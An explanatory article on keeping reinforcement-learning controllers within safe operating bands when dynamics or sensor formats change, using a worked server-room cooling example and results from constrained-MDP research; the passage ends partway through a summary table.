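# Keeping reinforcement-learning controllers within safe limits when dynamics or observation formats change

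## What does it mean to keep a changing system within a safe operating band?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trying actions and receiving a numerical score for their results. Engineers use it to build controllers for machines that are hard to model by hand, such as robots and data-centre cooling systems. Such a controller often has to earn a high score, for instance by saving electricity, while keeping a measured quantity, such as temperature, voltage, speed or queue length, between a lower and an upper limit. Staying within these limits gets harder when conditions differ from those in training, for example when a part fails, the load grows, or a software update changes the order of the sensor readings.

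The field has a standard vocabulary for this. The *state* is everything about the system at one moment that bears on what happens next. An *observation* is what reaches the controller, usually through sensors, and it may be noisy or incomplete. The *policy* is the learned rule that maps observations to actions. The *dynamics* describe how the state responds to actions and outside influences. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, write them, in slightly different letters, as

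s(t+1) = f_t( s(t), a(t), w(t) ),

where s is the state, a the action and w a random disturbance. The small subscript on f leaves room for the rule itself to change with time. After each step the controller receives a *reward*, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total. States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards together make up a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of the problem.

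A *safe operating band* is the range between a lower and an upper limit within which a measured quantity must stay. The model represents this band as a set of allowed states. The simplest way to track safety is to assign a cost of 1 to each time step outside that set and 0 to each step inside it. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) includes this scheme among seven common ways of writing a safety requirement. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a simulated running robot, assigning a cost of 1 to every step on which the robot moves faster than 3.2096 metres per second.

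### A server room in one equation

A server room with a single cooling unit is enough to make the problem concrete. Let T be the air temperature in °C, u the cooling setting, which runs from 0 (off) to 1 (full), and k the strength of the cooling unit in °C per minute. Each minute the temperature changes by

1.0 − k·u, with k = 2.0.

The servers alone would warm the room by 1.0 °C a minute. Cooling at u = 0.5 holds the temperature steady, and cooling at u = 1 lowers it by 1.0 °C a minute. The band is 18–27 °C and the room starts at 24 °C. If the cooling stops, the room reaches 27 °C after three minutes and is outside the band in the fourth. If the cooling sticks at full, the room reaches 18 °C after six minutes and is too cold in the seventh. The example leaves out a real room's hot spots, humidity limits and heat-storing walls, so a reader can check every number by hand.

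The band in the example is realistic. *Best Practices Guide for Energy-Efficient Data Center Design* (Van Geet and Sickinger, 2024) reproduces the 2021 thermal guidelines of ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, which recommend 18–27 °C for all four main classes of air-cooled equipment. These temperatures are for air at the equipment's intakes, so T in the example means intake temperature. The guidelines also give each class a wider "allowable" range, which is 15–32 °C for class A1, the strictest, and 5–45 °C for class A4. The recommended range is meant to keep equipment reliable at a reasonable energy cost. Manufacturers have tested that equipment functions within the allowable range, but this does not guarantee that it will be reliable there.

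So 27 °C is a judgement about risk, and some operators judge differently. In a letter to an official in Brussels, ASHRAE (2025) confirmed the 27 °C figure and named two companies that had gone above it, Facebook at 29.4 °C and Microsoft with a setting of 35 °C at its Dublin site. ASHRAE also advised against a blanket change and asked for an engineering evaluation of each site.

Operators save money by running close to the upper limit, because warmer intake air needs less cooling energy. Van Geet and Sickinger advise them to bring the most demanding intake close to 80 °F (about 27 °C), with a set point of 77–79 °F (25–26 °C) to leave room for error. A learned controller rewarded for saving electricity would also tend towards the upper limit. But a warmer room leaves the band sooner when the cooling stops. In the example, this takes two minutes from 26 °C, compared with four from 24 °C.

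### Budgets, probabilities and hard limits

"Stay in the band" can mean several things, and the differences matter most just after something breaks.

The commonest version in reinforcement learning is a budget. A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) adds a cost c and a limit d to the ordinary model and asks for the policy that will

maximise E[ Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ] subject to E[ Σ γ^t c(s_t, a_t) ] ≤ d.

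Here r is the reward, E is the average over all possible runs, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. This formulation is popular partly because, as Wachi and colleagues explain, cost has the same mathematical form as reward. An algorithm can multiply the cost by a weight, subtract it from the reward, and otherwise work much as before.

In a 1,000-minute run with no discounting and a budget of 10, the room must be in the band at least 99% of the time. Suppose a fault stops the cooling for eight minutes and the temperature climbs from 24 °C to 32 °C. When the unit comes back, the controller spends one more minute at u = 0.5 before switching to full, and five minutes later the room is down to 27 °C. The readings above the band, taken each minute, are 28, 29, 30, 31, 32, 32, 31, 30, 29 and 28 °C. The room is therefore outside the band for ten consecutive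 minutes and peaks at the top of the allowable range for class A1 equipment, yet the run meets its budget exactly if the other 990 minutes are in the band. Ten scattered minutes at 27.1 °C would use the same amount of the budget. A cost proportional to the degrees above the band would separate the two cases (30 degree-minutes against 1), but it still wouldn't limit how much of the total falls in one bad stretch.

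Averaging over runs loosens the requirement further. If a policy keeps the room inside the band throughout 99 of 100 runs but outside it for all 1,000 minutes of the other run, its expected cost is 10, which still meets the requirement.

Discounting can loosen the limit again. With γ = 0.99 per minute, a violation at minute 500 counts for less than 0.007, so a room that left the band at that moment and never came back would add less than 0.7 to the total. This happens when the budget applies only to cost counted from the start of the run, as in Wachi and colleagues' formulation. Coursey and colleagues impose the limit from every state, including an overheated room, which fixes the problem but is a much more demanding condition. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) instead tracks the safety allowance that remains at each moment,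 so that later decisions can reflect how much of it earlier ones have used.

A second kind of requirement limits the probability of violation. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write it for a whole run:

P( s_t is in the safe set for every t from 0 to N ) ≥ 1 − δ.

With δ = 0.01, at least 99 runs in 100 must have no violation. This differs from a limit on each step taken separately, which is the form Brunke and colleagues give. If the room had a 99% chance of being in the band at each minute, and the minutes were independent, its chance of staying in the band for 1,000 minutes would be about 4 in 100,000.

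The budget and the whole-run probability are loosely related. The probability of any violation can never exceed the expected number of violations, so a budget of 0.05 guarantees that at most 5% of runs leave the band, but a budget of 10 gives no such guarantee. The policy that ruins one run in 100 completely and a policy that spends ten minutes outside the band in every run both have an expected cost of 10, yet their probabilities of violation are 1% and 100%. Mestres and colleagues likewise note that a suitable choice of cost can make a budget imply the probability limit, but that the two are not equivalent. The probability limit also ignores how far and for how long a run leaves the band, so one minute at 27.1 °C and a whole day at 40 °C each count as one failed run.

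The strictest requirement is a hard limit, which means the state must be in the band at every step, with certainty. In the example with k = 2.0, this is trivial to meet because u = 0.5 holds 24 °C forever. In the minutes after an unannounced fault, there are formal limits on what any controller can guarantee. Brunke and colleagues observe that designers mix the levels in practice. Limits on actuators are usually hard (u cannot exceed 1 whatever the policy outputs), while limits on the state are often soft. An operator of the server room might reasonably set a budget for time above 27 °C and a hard limit at 32 °C.

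### When the system changes

So far, we have assumed that the dynamics stay fixed. A *regime* is a period during which the dynamics stay the same, and a *regime change* (some writers say phase shift) is an abrupt switch to different dynamics. The room is in one regime when k = 2.0 and in another when its filter is clogged and k is smaller.

Coursey and colleagues extend the CMDP to cover this by attaching an index τ to everything that may differ between regimes:

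( S, A, {p^(τ)}, {r^(τ)}, {C^(τ)}, {d^(τ)} ).

S and A are the states and actions; p, r, C and d are the transition probabilities, rewards, costs and limits. In regime τ, the policy should maximize reward while keeping expected cost under the limit, both in τ and in every regime it has already trained on. Its reward in those earlier regimes may also fall by no more than a small tolerance ε. This last condition guards against *catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of earlier competence when a network learns something new.

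The costs and limits are indexed because they can change too. A data-centre operator who replaces class A1 servers with class A2 machines, whose allowable range is 10–35 °C, may redraw the band even though the physics of the room has hardly changed. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, argues that constraints fixed at design time can become unsafe or needlessly cautious when conditions change. His example is driving, where a hidden variable represents factors such as traffic density and the aggressiveness of other drivers. It stays constant within an episode and changes between episodes. Variables like this, which identify the current regime and which the controller may not be able to see, are called *context*. In the server room, the context is k, which no sensor reports.

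Changes also differ in their timing. An abrupt change happens between one step and the next, as when a compressor trips, while a gradual one accumulates, as when dust builds up on a heat exchanger. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments* (Tomashevskiy, 2026), a review of the field, describes models that assume a bound on how fast the dynamics can drift, which lets a controller plan against the worst drift possible in the near future. A tripped compressor breaks that assumption. *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs* (Wei, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) instead assumes a *variation budget*, a cap on the sum of all changes in rewards, costs and transitions from one episode to the next. Such a sum gives little information about timing. If one simply added up the changes in k, a fall from 2.0 to 1.0 would count the same whether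 it came in one jump or in a hundred steps of 0.01, even though the two would pose very different problems for a controller with three minutes to respond.

Recurring change returns a controller to a regime it has met before, as when the seasons alternate or a machine breaks and is repaired. Coursey and colleagues use a running robot that starts intact, loses its back leg, gets it back, loses its front leg, and so on, with a change every million time steps. Their setting is easy in one respect, because the learning algorithm is told when each change takes place.

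The readings themselves can also change. The *observation schema* is the set of fields a policy receives, with their order, units, meaning and timing. A *schema change* alters it, even if the physical system stays the same. For example, if a new gateway reports room temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius, a reading of 24 becomes 75.2 although the room is no warmer. In the formula above, S and A carry no index, so the state has the same format in every regime and the model cannot represent a schema change. Real faults can change both the dynamics and the schema. When Coursey and colleagues remove a leg from their robot, its dynamics change and the observations for that limb disappear. The action vector keeps its length, but the entries for the missing joints no longer do anything. Either kind of change can make a trained policy choose badly, but for different reasons, so a remedy for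 one may not work for the other.

### Measuring an excursion

An *excursion* is a period when the quantity is outside the band. It has a length and a depth, and four measures describe most of what is useful to know about it. The table gives their values for the run described earlier, in which the cooling failed for eight minutes. Minute 0 is when the fault began.

| Measure | Definition | Value in the example |
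|---|---|---|
| Time outside the band | number of steps outside the limits, or their share of the run | 10 minutes, or 1% of 1,000 |
| Depth of excursion | greatest distance beyond the limit | 5 °C |
| Recovery time | time from the change until the quantity is back in the band and stays there | 14 minutes |
| Violation rate by time since the change | share of steps outside the band within successive intervals after the change | 70% in minutes 1–10, 30% in minutes 11–20, 0% afterwards |

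Averages hide what the last row shows. The same run has a violation rate of 1% overall but 70% in the first ten minutes after the fault. With many faults, an evaluator can align them at the moment of change and compute the violation rate for each interval across the whole set.

Authors often define recovery time by reward, so the term needs some care. In his review, Tomashevskiy considers adaptation complete when the gap between the best achievable performance and the actual performance falls below a threshold, and he separately requires the safety constraints to hold during the adjustment. This separate requirement is sensible because a controller that reacted to a fault by cooling less would save electricity and score well on a reward that counted only electricity use, even with the room at 35 °C. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026)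 also makes the speed of recovery part of the safety requirement, on the grounds that existing methods generally offer no working test for when the environment is changing faster than a controller can safely adapt.

Totals can also mislead because a surplus in one episode can cancel a shortfall in another. Wei and colleagues define violation as the sum, over all episodes, of the shortfall from the required level, with a surplus counted as negative. If the requirement is 990 minutes in the band out of every 1,000, an episode with 980 and an episode with 1,000 add up to a violation of zero. Their theorem guarantees zero violation in this sense once the number of episodes is large enough, but there could still be a bad episode after every fault, provided that the surplus from fault-free episodes offsets the shortfalls. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*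 (2026) uses a stricter count, called strong violation, in which a surplus counts as zero, so the same two episodes add up to a violation of 10.

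## How do changed dynamics and changed observations make a trained policy fail?

After a change, a trained policy can go wrong because the same action now has a different effect, or because the same situation now produces a different input. Both can happen in the server room. Suppose that training has produced the policy

u = 0.5 + 0.1·(T − 24), limited to the range 0 to 1.

The policy in this example is a straight line so that a reader can check every step, whereas a real learned policy would usually be a neural network with many inputs. At 24 °C the policy sets the cooling to 0.5, which balances the heat from the servers. Each further degree adds 0.1, which control engineers call the *gain*. With k = 2.0, a room at 26 °C gets u = 0.7, cools by 0.4 °C in the next minute and continues back towards 24 °C.

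### A chiller that loses capacity

Now a fault cuts k from 2.0 to 1.2. At u = 0.5 the unit removes only 0.6 °C a minute, so the room starts to warm by 0.4 °C a minute. The policy raises the cooling as the temperature climbs, and the warming slows. It stops where cooling balances heat again, at u = 0.833, but the policy only chooses that setting at 27.3 °C. After n minutes the temperature is

T(n) = 24 + 3.33·(1 − 0.88^n),

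which is just under 27 °C at minute 18 and 27.04 °C at minute 19. The room then stays too warm until someone repairs the unit. In a 1,000-minute run it would spend 982 minutes outside the band, though never by more than a third of a degree.

The chiller is still strong enough for the job. At full power it would cool the room by 0.2 °C a minute, but this policy doesn't choose full power below 29 °C. With a gain of 0.2, the policy would reach u = 0.833 at 25.7 °C, and the room would stay inside the band. In general the room settles at

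24 + (1/k − 0.5) / gain.

A gain of 0.1 therefore keeps the temperature at or below 27 °C as long as k is at least 1.25. A gain of 0.2 does so down to k = 1.0, and below that no policy could hold the temperature.

Neither version of the policy observes k, but the fault raises the temperature, and the policy responds by cooling more. Even the weaker version offsets most of the fault's effect this way. With u fixed at 0.5, the room would pass 27 °C in the eighth minute and keep warming.

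### A sensor that switches to Fahrenheit

Suppose instead that the chiller is healthy, with k = 2.0 and the room at 24 °C, but a software update makes the sensor gateway report Fahrenheit. The policy receives 75.2. Its formula gives 0.5 + 0.1·51.2 = 5.62, which the limit cuts to 1, so the unit cools at full power. A minute later the room is at 23 °C and the reading is 73.4, so the policy still commands full power. The room reaches 18 °C after six minutes, just as it would with the cooling stuck at full. After ten minutes it is at 14 °C, below even the allowable range for class A1 equipment.

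Feedback still operates in this room. The policy would ease off once the reading fell below 29 (−1.7 °C), and in theory the room would settle at 24 °F (−4.4 °C), though a real cooling unit would cut out long before that. The loop still holds the reading at 24, but the reading is now in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius. Raising the gain, which fixed the chiller fault, does not help here, because with any positive gain the room can only settle at a reading of 24.

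Feedback can correct for a change in dynamics because the measurement shows the resulting error. When the measurement itself is wrong, the policy's corrections push the system outside its limits. Smaller input errors have the same effect. If the sensor reads 4 °C too low, the policy steers the room to 28 °C, and the temperature leaves the band in the seventh minute. *Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees* (2026) simulates this situation, with fixed physics and a drifting relation between state and measurement. In that simulation, a standard predictive controller, which plans with a model of the system, had a persistent tracking error.

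### From one wrong action to unfamiliar states

A policy learns only from the states it visits in training. If the room stayed between 20 and 27 °C throughout, training did not determine what a neural network would output at 14 °C, and the network may not extrapolate as predictably as the straight-line policy. A wrong action can therefore move the system into unfamiliar states, where the next action is less reliable and can move it further away.

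The Fahrenheit fault creates both kinds of unfamiliarity. The input of 75.2 is immediately far outside the training range, while the room temperature is still ordinary. Ten minutes later, the room is at 14°C, a temperature the network has never had to handle. Restoring the Celsius feed then gives the network a correct but unfamiliar reading, so repairing the sensor doesn't guarantee a recovery.

*LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) measures this effect in models that control robot arms. On one suite of tasks, the average success rate across the models tested fell from 26.2% to 0.3% after a failure. On another, it fell from 35.5% to 4.0%. The paper attributes the drop to compounding distribution shift, but part of it may occur simply because a toppled object can be harder to grasp than an upright one. These are general manipulation models, not specifically products of reinforcement learning, so the figures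 illustrate the mechanism but don't show how large the effect would be for a cooling or voltage controller.

### Five places where a change can enter

*Distribution shift* is the usual name for a mismatch between the conditions a policy learned under and those it meets later. Writers have used it for so many different mismatches that a claim of robustness to distribution shift may mean very little. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, sort shifts by the part of the interaction that changed. One step of control involves a state s, an observation o, an action a, a next state s′ and a reward r. Their joint probability splits into five factors:

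p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′).

The chiller fault changes p(s′ | s, a), the transition dynamics. The Fahrenheit fault changes p(o | s), the observation mechanism. A restart after a power cut, with the room at 30 °C, changes the initial state, which p(s) represents at the start of an episode. A new electricity tariff may change the reward. The remaining factor, policy implementation, changes when the same learned parameters produce different actions, for example because a cheaper chip rounds the network's outputs.

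Timing is a separate matter in this scheme. Any of the five can change between training and deployment, during operation, or both.

Two simultaneous changes can also hide each other. In an example from the paper, an agent starts on the left 70% of the time. After the change, it starts on the right 70% of the time, but its camera image is mirrored, so "left" still appears in 70% of first observations. The fault may become visible only when the agent moves.

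Wibowo and colleagues first reanalyse results from *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a benchmark with more than 60 tasks, to see how much the source of a shift matters. A policy for a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah was trained without noise using PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, then tested with random noise in either its observations or its actions. At a standard deviation of 0.10, observation noise cut the total reward from 5,751 to 901, a loss of 84%. Action noise, which is a change in dynamics under the taxonomy, cut it to 3,790, a loss of 34%. At a standard deviation of 0.15, the losses were 89% and 47%. This fits the contrast between the two room faults, but it doesn't show that observation faults are worse in general, because noise with the same standard deviation may be a more severe disturbance in one case than in the other.

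In their own experiments, an agent must reach one target on a 30 × 30 grid with ten obstacles, and it sees only the cells around it. They train three standard algorithms, DQN, A2C and PPO, for 400 episodes. They change one component after episode 250, and learning continues. The table gives the mean success rate over the 150 episodes after the change, averaged over five runs. The column headings give the rate before the change.

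| Component | Change after episode 250 | DQN (96% before) | A2C (81% before) | PPO (73% before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | agent starts on the right side instead of the bottom | 55% | 72% | 59% |
| Transition dynamics | obstacles start to move, one cell per step | 80% | 59% | 46% |
| Reward | larger penalty for moving, smaller ones for collisions, smaller prize | 75% | 63% | 68% |
| Observation mechanism | the agent's view shifts by one cell in both directions | 44% | 56% | 76% |
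| Policy implementation | rounding of the network's outputs | 87% | 82% | 81% |

All three algorithms did worse under every shift than in runs without one, although some success rates were higher after the change than before it because the agents were still improving at episode 250. DQN and A2C did worst under the observation shift, while PPO did worst with moving obstacles. For DQN, the averages in the paper imply a success rate of about 99% over the same 150 episodes without a shift, so the one-cell displacement more than halved it.

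The grid world changes one component and keeps everything else the same, so the results show that an algorithm's robustness depends on what changed, and that testing one component can't replace testing the others. The results can't be used to rank the components by danger, because nobody can say whether a one-cell displacement is as large a change as a moving obstacle. They also vary widely between runs, and several differences between algorithms are small compared with that variation.

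The results have two further limits as evidence about safety. First, the agents keep learning after the change, which brings its own safety problems and means the table mixes the initial damage with later relearning. The paper reports the immediate effect separately, but it calculates success as a moving average over 50 episodes. A single episode can shift that average by at most two percentage points, so it is far too coarse to show how badly a policy does in its first moments after a fault. Second, the task has no range that the agent must stay within, so the results count missed targets but don't show how long or how far an agent would stray outside one.

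Wibowo and colleagues find a similar unevenness within one component when they reanalyse an older benchmark for vision-based control. On tasks with a simulated robot hand, a method called PIE-G lost about 17% of its performance under a small change of camera view and 81% under a large one. Its loss rose only from 24% to 30% when the change of colours was made harder. These losses are approximate because they rest on training scores read off published graphs. Wibowo and colleagues also classify eleven earlier studies of robustness and adaptation, none of which tests a change in the observation mechanism or the policy implementation. The selection is illustrative, so such tests may exist elsewhere.

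### Which schema changes raise an error?

A schema change is a change in the observation mechanism, often caused by ordinary software maintenance. Whether anyone notices it depends largely on the code between the sensors and the policy. A typical network accepts a fixed-length list of numbers and rejects a list of any other length, but it cannot check what each number means.

| Change to the feed | Example in the server room | Error or silent failure |
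|---|---|---|
| Renamed field | "temp_in" becomes "inlet_temp" | error if the code looks fields up by name; silent if it fills in a default |
| Reordered fields | temperature and humidity swap places | silent: a humidity of 45% becomes 45 °C, and the unit cools at full power |
| Rescaled field | Celsius becomes Fahrenheit | silent |
| Missing field | the temperature reading drops out | error if the list gets shorter; silent if the code inserts 0 or the last value |
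| Added field | a humidity reading arrives ahead of temperature | error if the list gets longer; silent if the code cuts off the surplus at the end |
| Delayed field | readings arrive eight minutes late | silent |
| Redefined field | "temperature" now means air leaving the servers | silent: if that air is 10 °C warmer, the room settles at 14 °C |

Code written to keep a system running can make it fail silently when a crash would have raised an alarm. If the gateway replaces a missing temperature with 0, the policy switches off the cooling and the room's temperature leaves the band in the fourth minute.

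These faults can also begin in development. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that observation bugs are hard to see because the network can still train on faulty inputs, and slow learning may then look like a weakness of the algorithm. The book lists misordered features among the common failures. Typically, the policy stops working after someone reorganises the code. Robotics has the same problem with images. *XPolicyLab* (2026), a common interface for robot policies, sets colour order and image layout in one place to remove what it calls "silent faults", in which training and evaluation follow different conventions.

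The damage from a silent change depends on how it affects the feedback loop. A change of units or a constant offset shifts the temperature at which the room settles, and the new temperature may be harmless or dangerous. Replacing temperature with humidity breaks the loop if cooling has little effect on humidity. The reading stays at 45, so the unit runs at full power however cold the room gets. The worst change reverses the loop. If a supplier redefines the field as the margin below the upper limit, 27 − T, the policy receives 3 at 24 °C and switches the cooling off. As the room warms, the number falls further, so the cooling stays off.

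Some silent changes have no effect until another fault occurs. If the sensor freezes at 24, the policy holds u at 0.5, which is the right setting while k = 2.0. If the chiller then drops to k = 1.2, u stays at 0.5, so the room warms by 0.4 °C a minute and leaves the band in the eighth minute.

Delayed readings can make the policy correct an error that no longer exists. With k = 2.0 and a gain of 0.1, small disturbances still die out when readings are seven minutes old, but at eight minutes each swing is larger than the one before. With a gain of 0.2, disturbances die out only if readings are no more than three minutes old. The higher gain that protected the room from the chiller fault therefore leaves it more vulnerable to delayed readings, and no single gain is best against both.

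Missing or moved sensors can also make a policy fail, even one trained to handle some sensor problems. *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (2026) describes a policy for shaping the hot gas in a simulated fusion device. The policy trained with a random 10% of its sensors switched off, so it usually had about 103 working sensors and rarely fewer than 80. When far fewer remained, even choosing the most informative ones couldn't make up for the lack of training with so few. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fluid Controls* (2026), policies trained with one arrangement of sensors typically performed poorly after small shifts in sensor position, which left the list of fields unchanged but made each number describe a different place.

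### Measured losses under changed physics and faulty sensors

Buildings offer the closest comparison with the server room. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to keep each room of a simulated house in Stockholm's climate within 1 °C of a set point that varied between 19 and 21 °C. They then tested it, without further training, on versions of the house with poorer insulation, windows or materials. The average violation of the comfort band stayed near 0.1 °C in most versions and reached about 0.5 °C in the worst. Energy use rose in every version. Feedback would produce this result, because a leakier house cools faster, so the policy receives lower temperature readings and heats more. But an average over a heating season can hide a few very cold nights, so the result is better evidence of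 average comfort than of staying within a hard limit.

Results from simulated robots vary more. In *Multi-Horizon Future Discovery for Physics-Informed Exploration* (2026), policies for walking, hopping and running faced 1.5 times the gravity or mass, or twice the friction or damping, again without retraining. On average, they kept 69% to 82% of their original reward, depending on the training method. *PiHand* (2026) reports a wider spread for simulated hands that handle objects. At four times the normal object mass, one method lost 12% of its success rate, while two others lost 53% and 67%. These figures come from a single training run per method, so the exact gaps may differ in repeated runs.

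A large change in a physical parameter doesn't always make a test demanding. In a pilot for *RoboAda* (2026), making objects 20 times heavier left a robot policy's success unchanged, and so did cutting friction to a tenth. The researchers had to raise the mass to 100 and 200 times the original, at which the median object weighed 2.3 and 4.5 kg. The median object must have started at about 23 grams, so it still weighed less than half a kilogram at 20 times its original mass. By comparison, the server-room policy with gain 0.1 fails after k falls by only 40%. The size of the change can matter less than how much spare capacity the system has and how much of it the policy will use.

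Learned policies can withstand sensor faults better than classical controllers. *Learning to Fly* (2026) compares drone controllers trained with PPO against classical ones. Visual noise cut the reward of the learned controllers by 25–27% and that of the classical ones by 37–39%. More than 97% of the learned controllers' flights survived, compared with about 85–87% for the classical controllers. Brief losses of the image had little effect on either. In clean conditions, however, the learned controllers tracked their target somewhat less well than the classical ones.

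Sensor errors can change many decisions without much physical effect. Saad Saoud (2026), in *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin*, simulated a simple rule that boosts ventilation when carbon dioxide reaches 1,000 parts per million. Under normal sensor drift, 2.6% of the rule's decisions differed from those of an identical rule given the true values. Eight times as much drift raised this to 7.0%, but air quality, energy use and comfort barely changed. One reason is that the ventilation boost had little effect. Carbon dioxide was over the threshold 41% of the time with perfect information and 48% of the time with no boost at all, so even constant mistakes could do only limited harm. The server room's cooling unit can move the temperature from one end of the band to the other in nine minutes, so the server room can tolerate much less sensor error.

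## How safe can any controller be just after an unannounced change?

No controller can respond to a fault before a reading reveals it. Until then, it receives the same data as it would without the fault, so it chooses the same action. The outcome in those first minutes depends on physics and on the system's state when the fault occurred, and a better learning algorithm can't change either of these.

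### Margin divided by drift

Suppose the server room is at 24 °C with the cooling at u = 0.5, and a fault cuts k to 0.8. Full cooling now removes 0.8 °C a minute while the servers add 1.0 °C, so the room warms by at least 0.2 °C a minute under any policy. Even if the controller switched to full power at once, the room would reach the 27 °C limit after 15 minutes. To stop the warming, someone has to cut the heat load by at least a fifth, for example by moving computing jobs to another site.

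If k falls to 1.2 instead, full power can still cool the room, and the problem is time. With u left at 0.5, the room warms by 0.4 °C a minute. It has 3 °C to go before the limit, which leaves 3/0.4 = 7.5 minutes to detect the fault and respond. In general,

time available = margin / drift,

where the margin is the distance to the limit and the drift is the speed towards it under the current action.

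| k after the fault | Warming at u = 0.5 (°C/min) | Time to 27 °C from 24 °C | Time to 27 °C from 26 °C | Change at full cooling (°C/min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.2 | 15 min | 5 min | −0.6 |
| 1.2 | 0.4 | 7.5 min | 2.5 min | −0.2 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 6 min | 2 min | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 5 min | 1.7 min | +0.2 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 3 min | 1 min | +1.0 |

These times assume that the controller does nothing in response to the change. Ordinary feedback extends them. The policy with a gain of 0.1 kept the room below 27 °C for 18 minutes after k fell to 1.2. This benefit is lost if the sensor freezes. Slow equipment also leaves less time for detection. If the compressor needs three minutes before it delivers any extra cooling, only 4.5 of the 7.5 minutes remain.

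If the controller misses the deadline, the room stays too warm for longer than the delay itself. Suppose the controller goes to full power 12 minutes after k fell to 1.2. By then the room has reached 28.8 °C and has been too warm for 4.5 minutes. It cools at only 0.2 °C a minute, so it needs another nine minutes to get back to 27 °C. Each minute of delay past the deadline therefore adds three minutes to the time the room is too warm. At k = 1.6, where the recovery is faster than the drift, each minute adds only 1.33 minutes.

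An operator can thus promise a hard limit only against a stated list of faults, and only with a stated starting margin.

### Regret and violation over many episodes

Learning theorists usually ask a different question: how much does an algorithm lose in total, over a long series of episodes, while the system keeps changing? They compare it with an ideal controller that knows every change in advance. Let V_m be the expected reward of the algorithm's policy in episode m, and V*_m that of the best policy for that episode. The *dynamic regret* is

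Σ ( V*_m − V_m ),

summed over all M episodes. If it grows more slowly than M, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

How slowly regret can grow depends on the variation budget, which caps the sum of all changes. Dam (2025), in *Optimal Regret Bounds via Low-Rank Structured Variation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, cites a proof that in some environments any algorithm must incur regret of order B^(1/3)·n^(2/3), where B is the budget and n is the number of time steps. For a fixed budget, Dam improves this to roughly √n when a few hidden factors drive most of the change, as when rain slows many roads at once. Neither result involves a safety limit.

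Safety needs a second total. Let G_m be the expected number of minutes in the band in episode m, and b_m the number required. Ding and Lavaei (2023), in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, define the violation as

max( 0, Σ ( b_m − G_m ) ).

Ding and Lavaei let a good episode cancel a bad one, as in the definition that Wei and colleagues use. They justify this with the examples of energy systems and supply chains, where supply has to match demand only over the long run. They also point out that an algorithm may be unable to meet an unknown, changing constraint in every episode.

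Their algorithm raises the weight on safety after a shortfall, discards old data and restarts its learning on a fixed schedule. It must be given the variation budgets in advance. In addition, either some policy must beat the safety requirement by a known amount in every episode, or the requirement must be achievable in every episode and the algorithm must be told how much the constraint will vary between restarts. In problems with finitely many states and actions, the total violation over M episodes can grow as M^(2/3) under the first condition. Under the second, the rate is between M^(3/4) and M^(5/6), depending on how the user trades safety against reward. At M^(2/3), a thousandfold increase in the number of episodes cuts the average violation per episode tenfold.

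This theory can accommodate abrupt faults, since a limited number of switches uses a limited amount of the budget, but it does not apply when no policy can meet the requirement. With k = 0.8, even the best policy keeps a room that starts at 24 °C in the band for only 15 minutes. No policy can reach 990 minutes out of 1,000, so both conditions fail.

Wei and colleagues bring the total shortfall to zero by aiming above the requirement, for example at 992 minutes in the band when the rule is 990. Forty-five episodes at 992 minutes then offset one in which a fault left only 900. In the finite-table setting, regret grows as M^(4/5) if the algorithm knows the variation budget and as M^(8/9) if it doesn't.

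The theorem for a known budget needs some policy that beats the requirement by an amount x in every episode. It also needs a great many episodes:

M ≥ ( 16·√(S·A·H^6·ι^3) / x )^5, with ι = 128·log( √(2·S·A·H)·M ).

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and H is the length of an episode. A crude version of the room might have ten temperatures, two cooling settings and 1,000-minute episodes. The margin x can be at most 10 minutes, because no policy can exceed 1,000 minutes. The condition then requires about 10^82 episodes. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the algorithm may behave well far sooner, but the theorem does not cover any run that a real machine could complete.

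Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Non-Stationary Rewards and Constraints*, use the stricter count known as strong violation,

Σ max( 0, b_m − G_m ),

since, as they put it for self-driving cars, avoiding one collision does not repair an earlier crash. They bound both regret and violation by about √M + C. The quantity C adds up, over all episodes, how far the average rewards and costs lie from the single fixed set that fits them best. In the worst case C grows in proportion to M and the guarantee becomes empty. This agrees with an earlier impossibility result by Mannor and co-workers: if constraints can change arbitrarily, no algorithm can keep both totals growing more slowly than M when the comparison policy has to satisfy the constraints only on average.

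This model requires the dynamics to stay fixed, so it excludes the chiller fault, but it does cover a change to the allowed temperature band. If the operator lowers the upper limit to 25 °C for 20 episodes out of 1,000, C is proportional to 20. If the 25 °C limit instead stays in force from the midpoint on, C is proportional to 500, although the rule changed only once. A variation budget is larger for the temporary change, which counts twice, at its start and its end, than for the lasting change, which counts once.

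| Result | What may change | Main assumptions | Bound on total violation | Can later slack offset an early shortfall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and Lavaei | rewards, constraints, dynamics | known budgets; an achievable requirement in every episode | M^(2/3) to M^(5/6) | yes |
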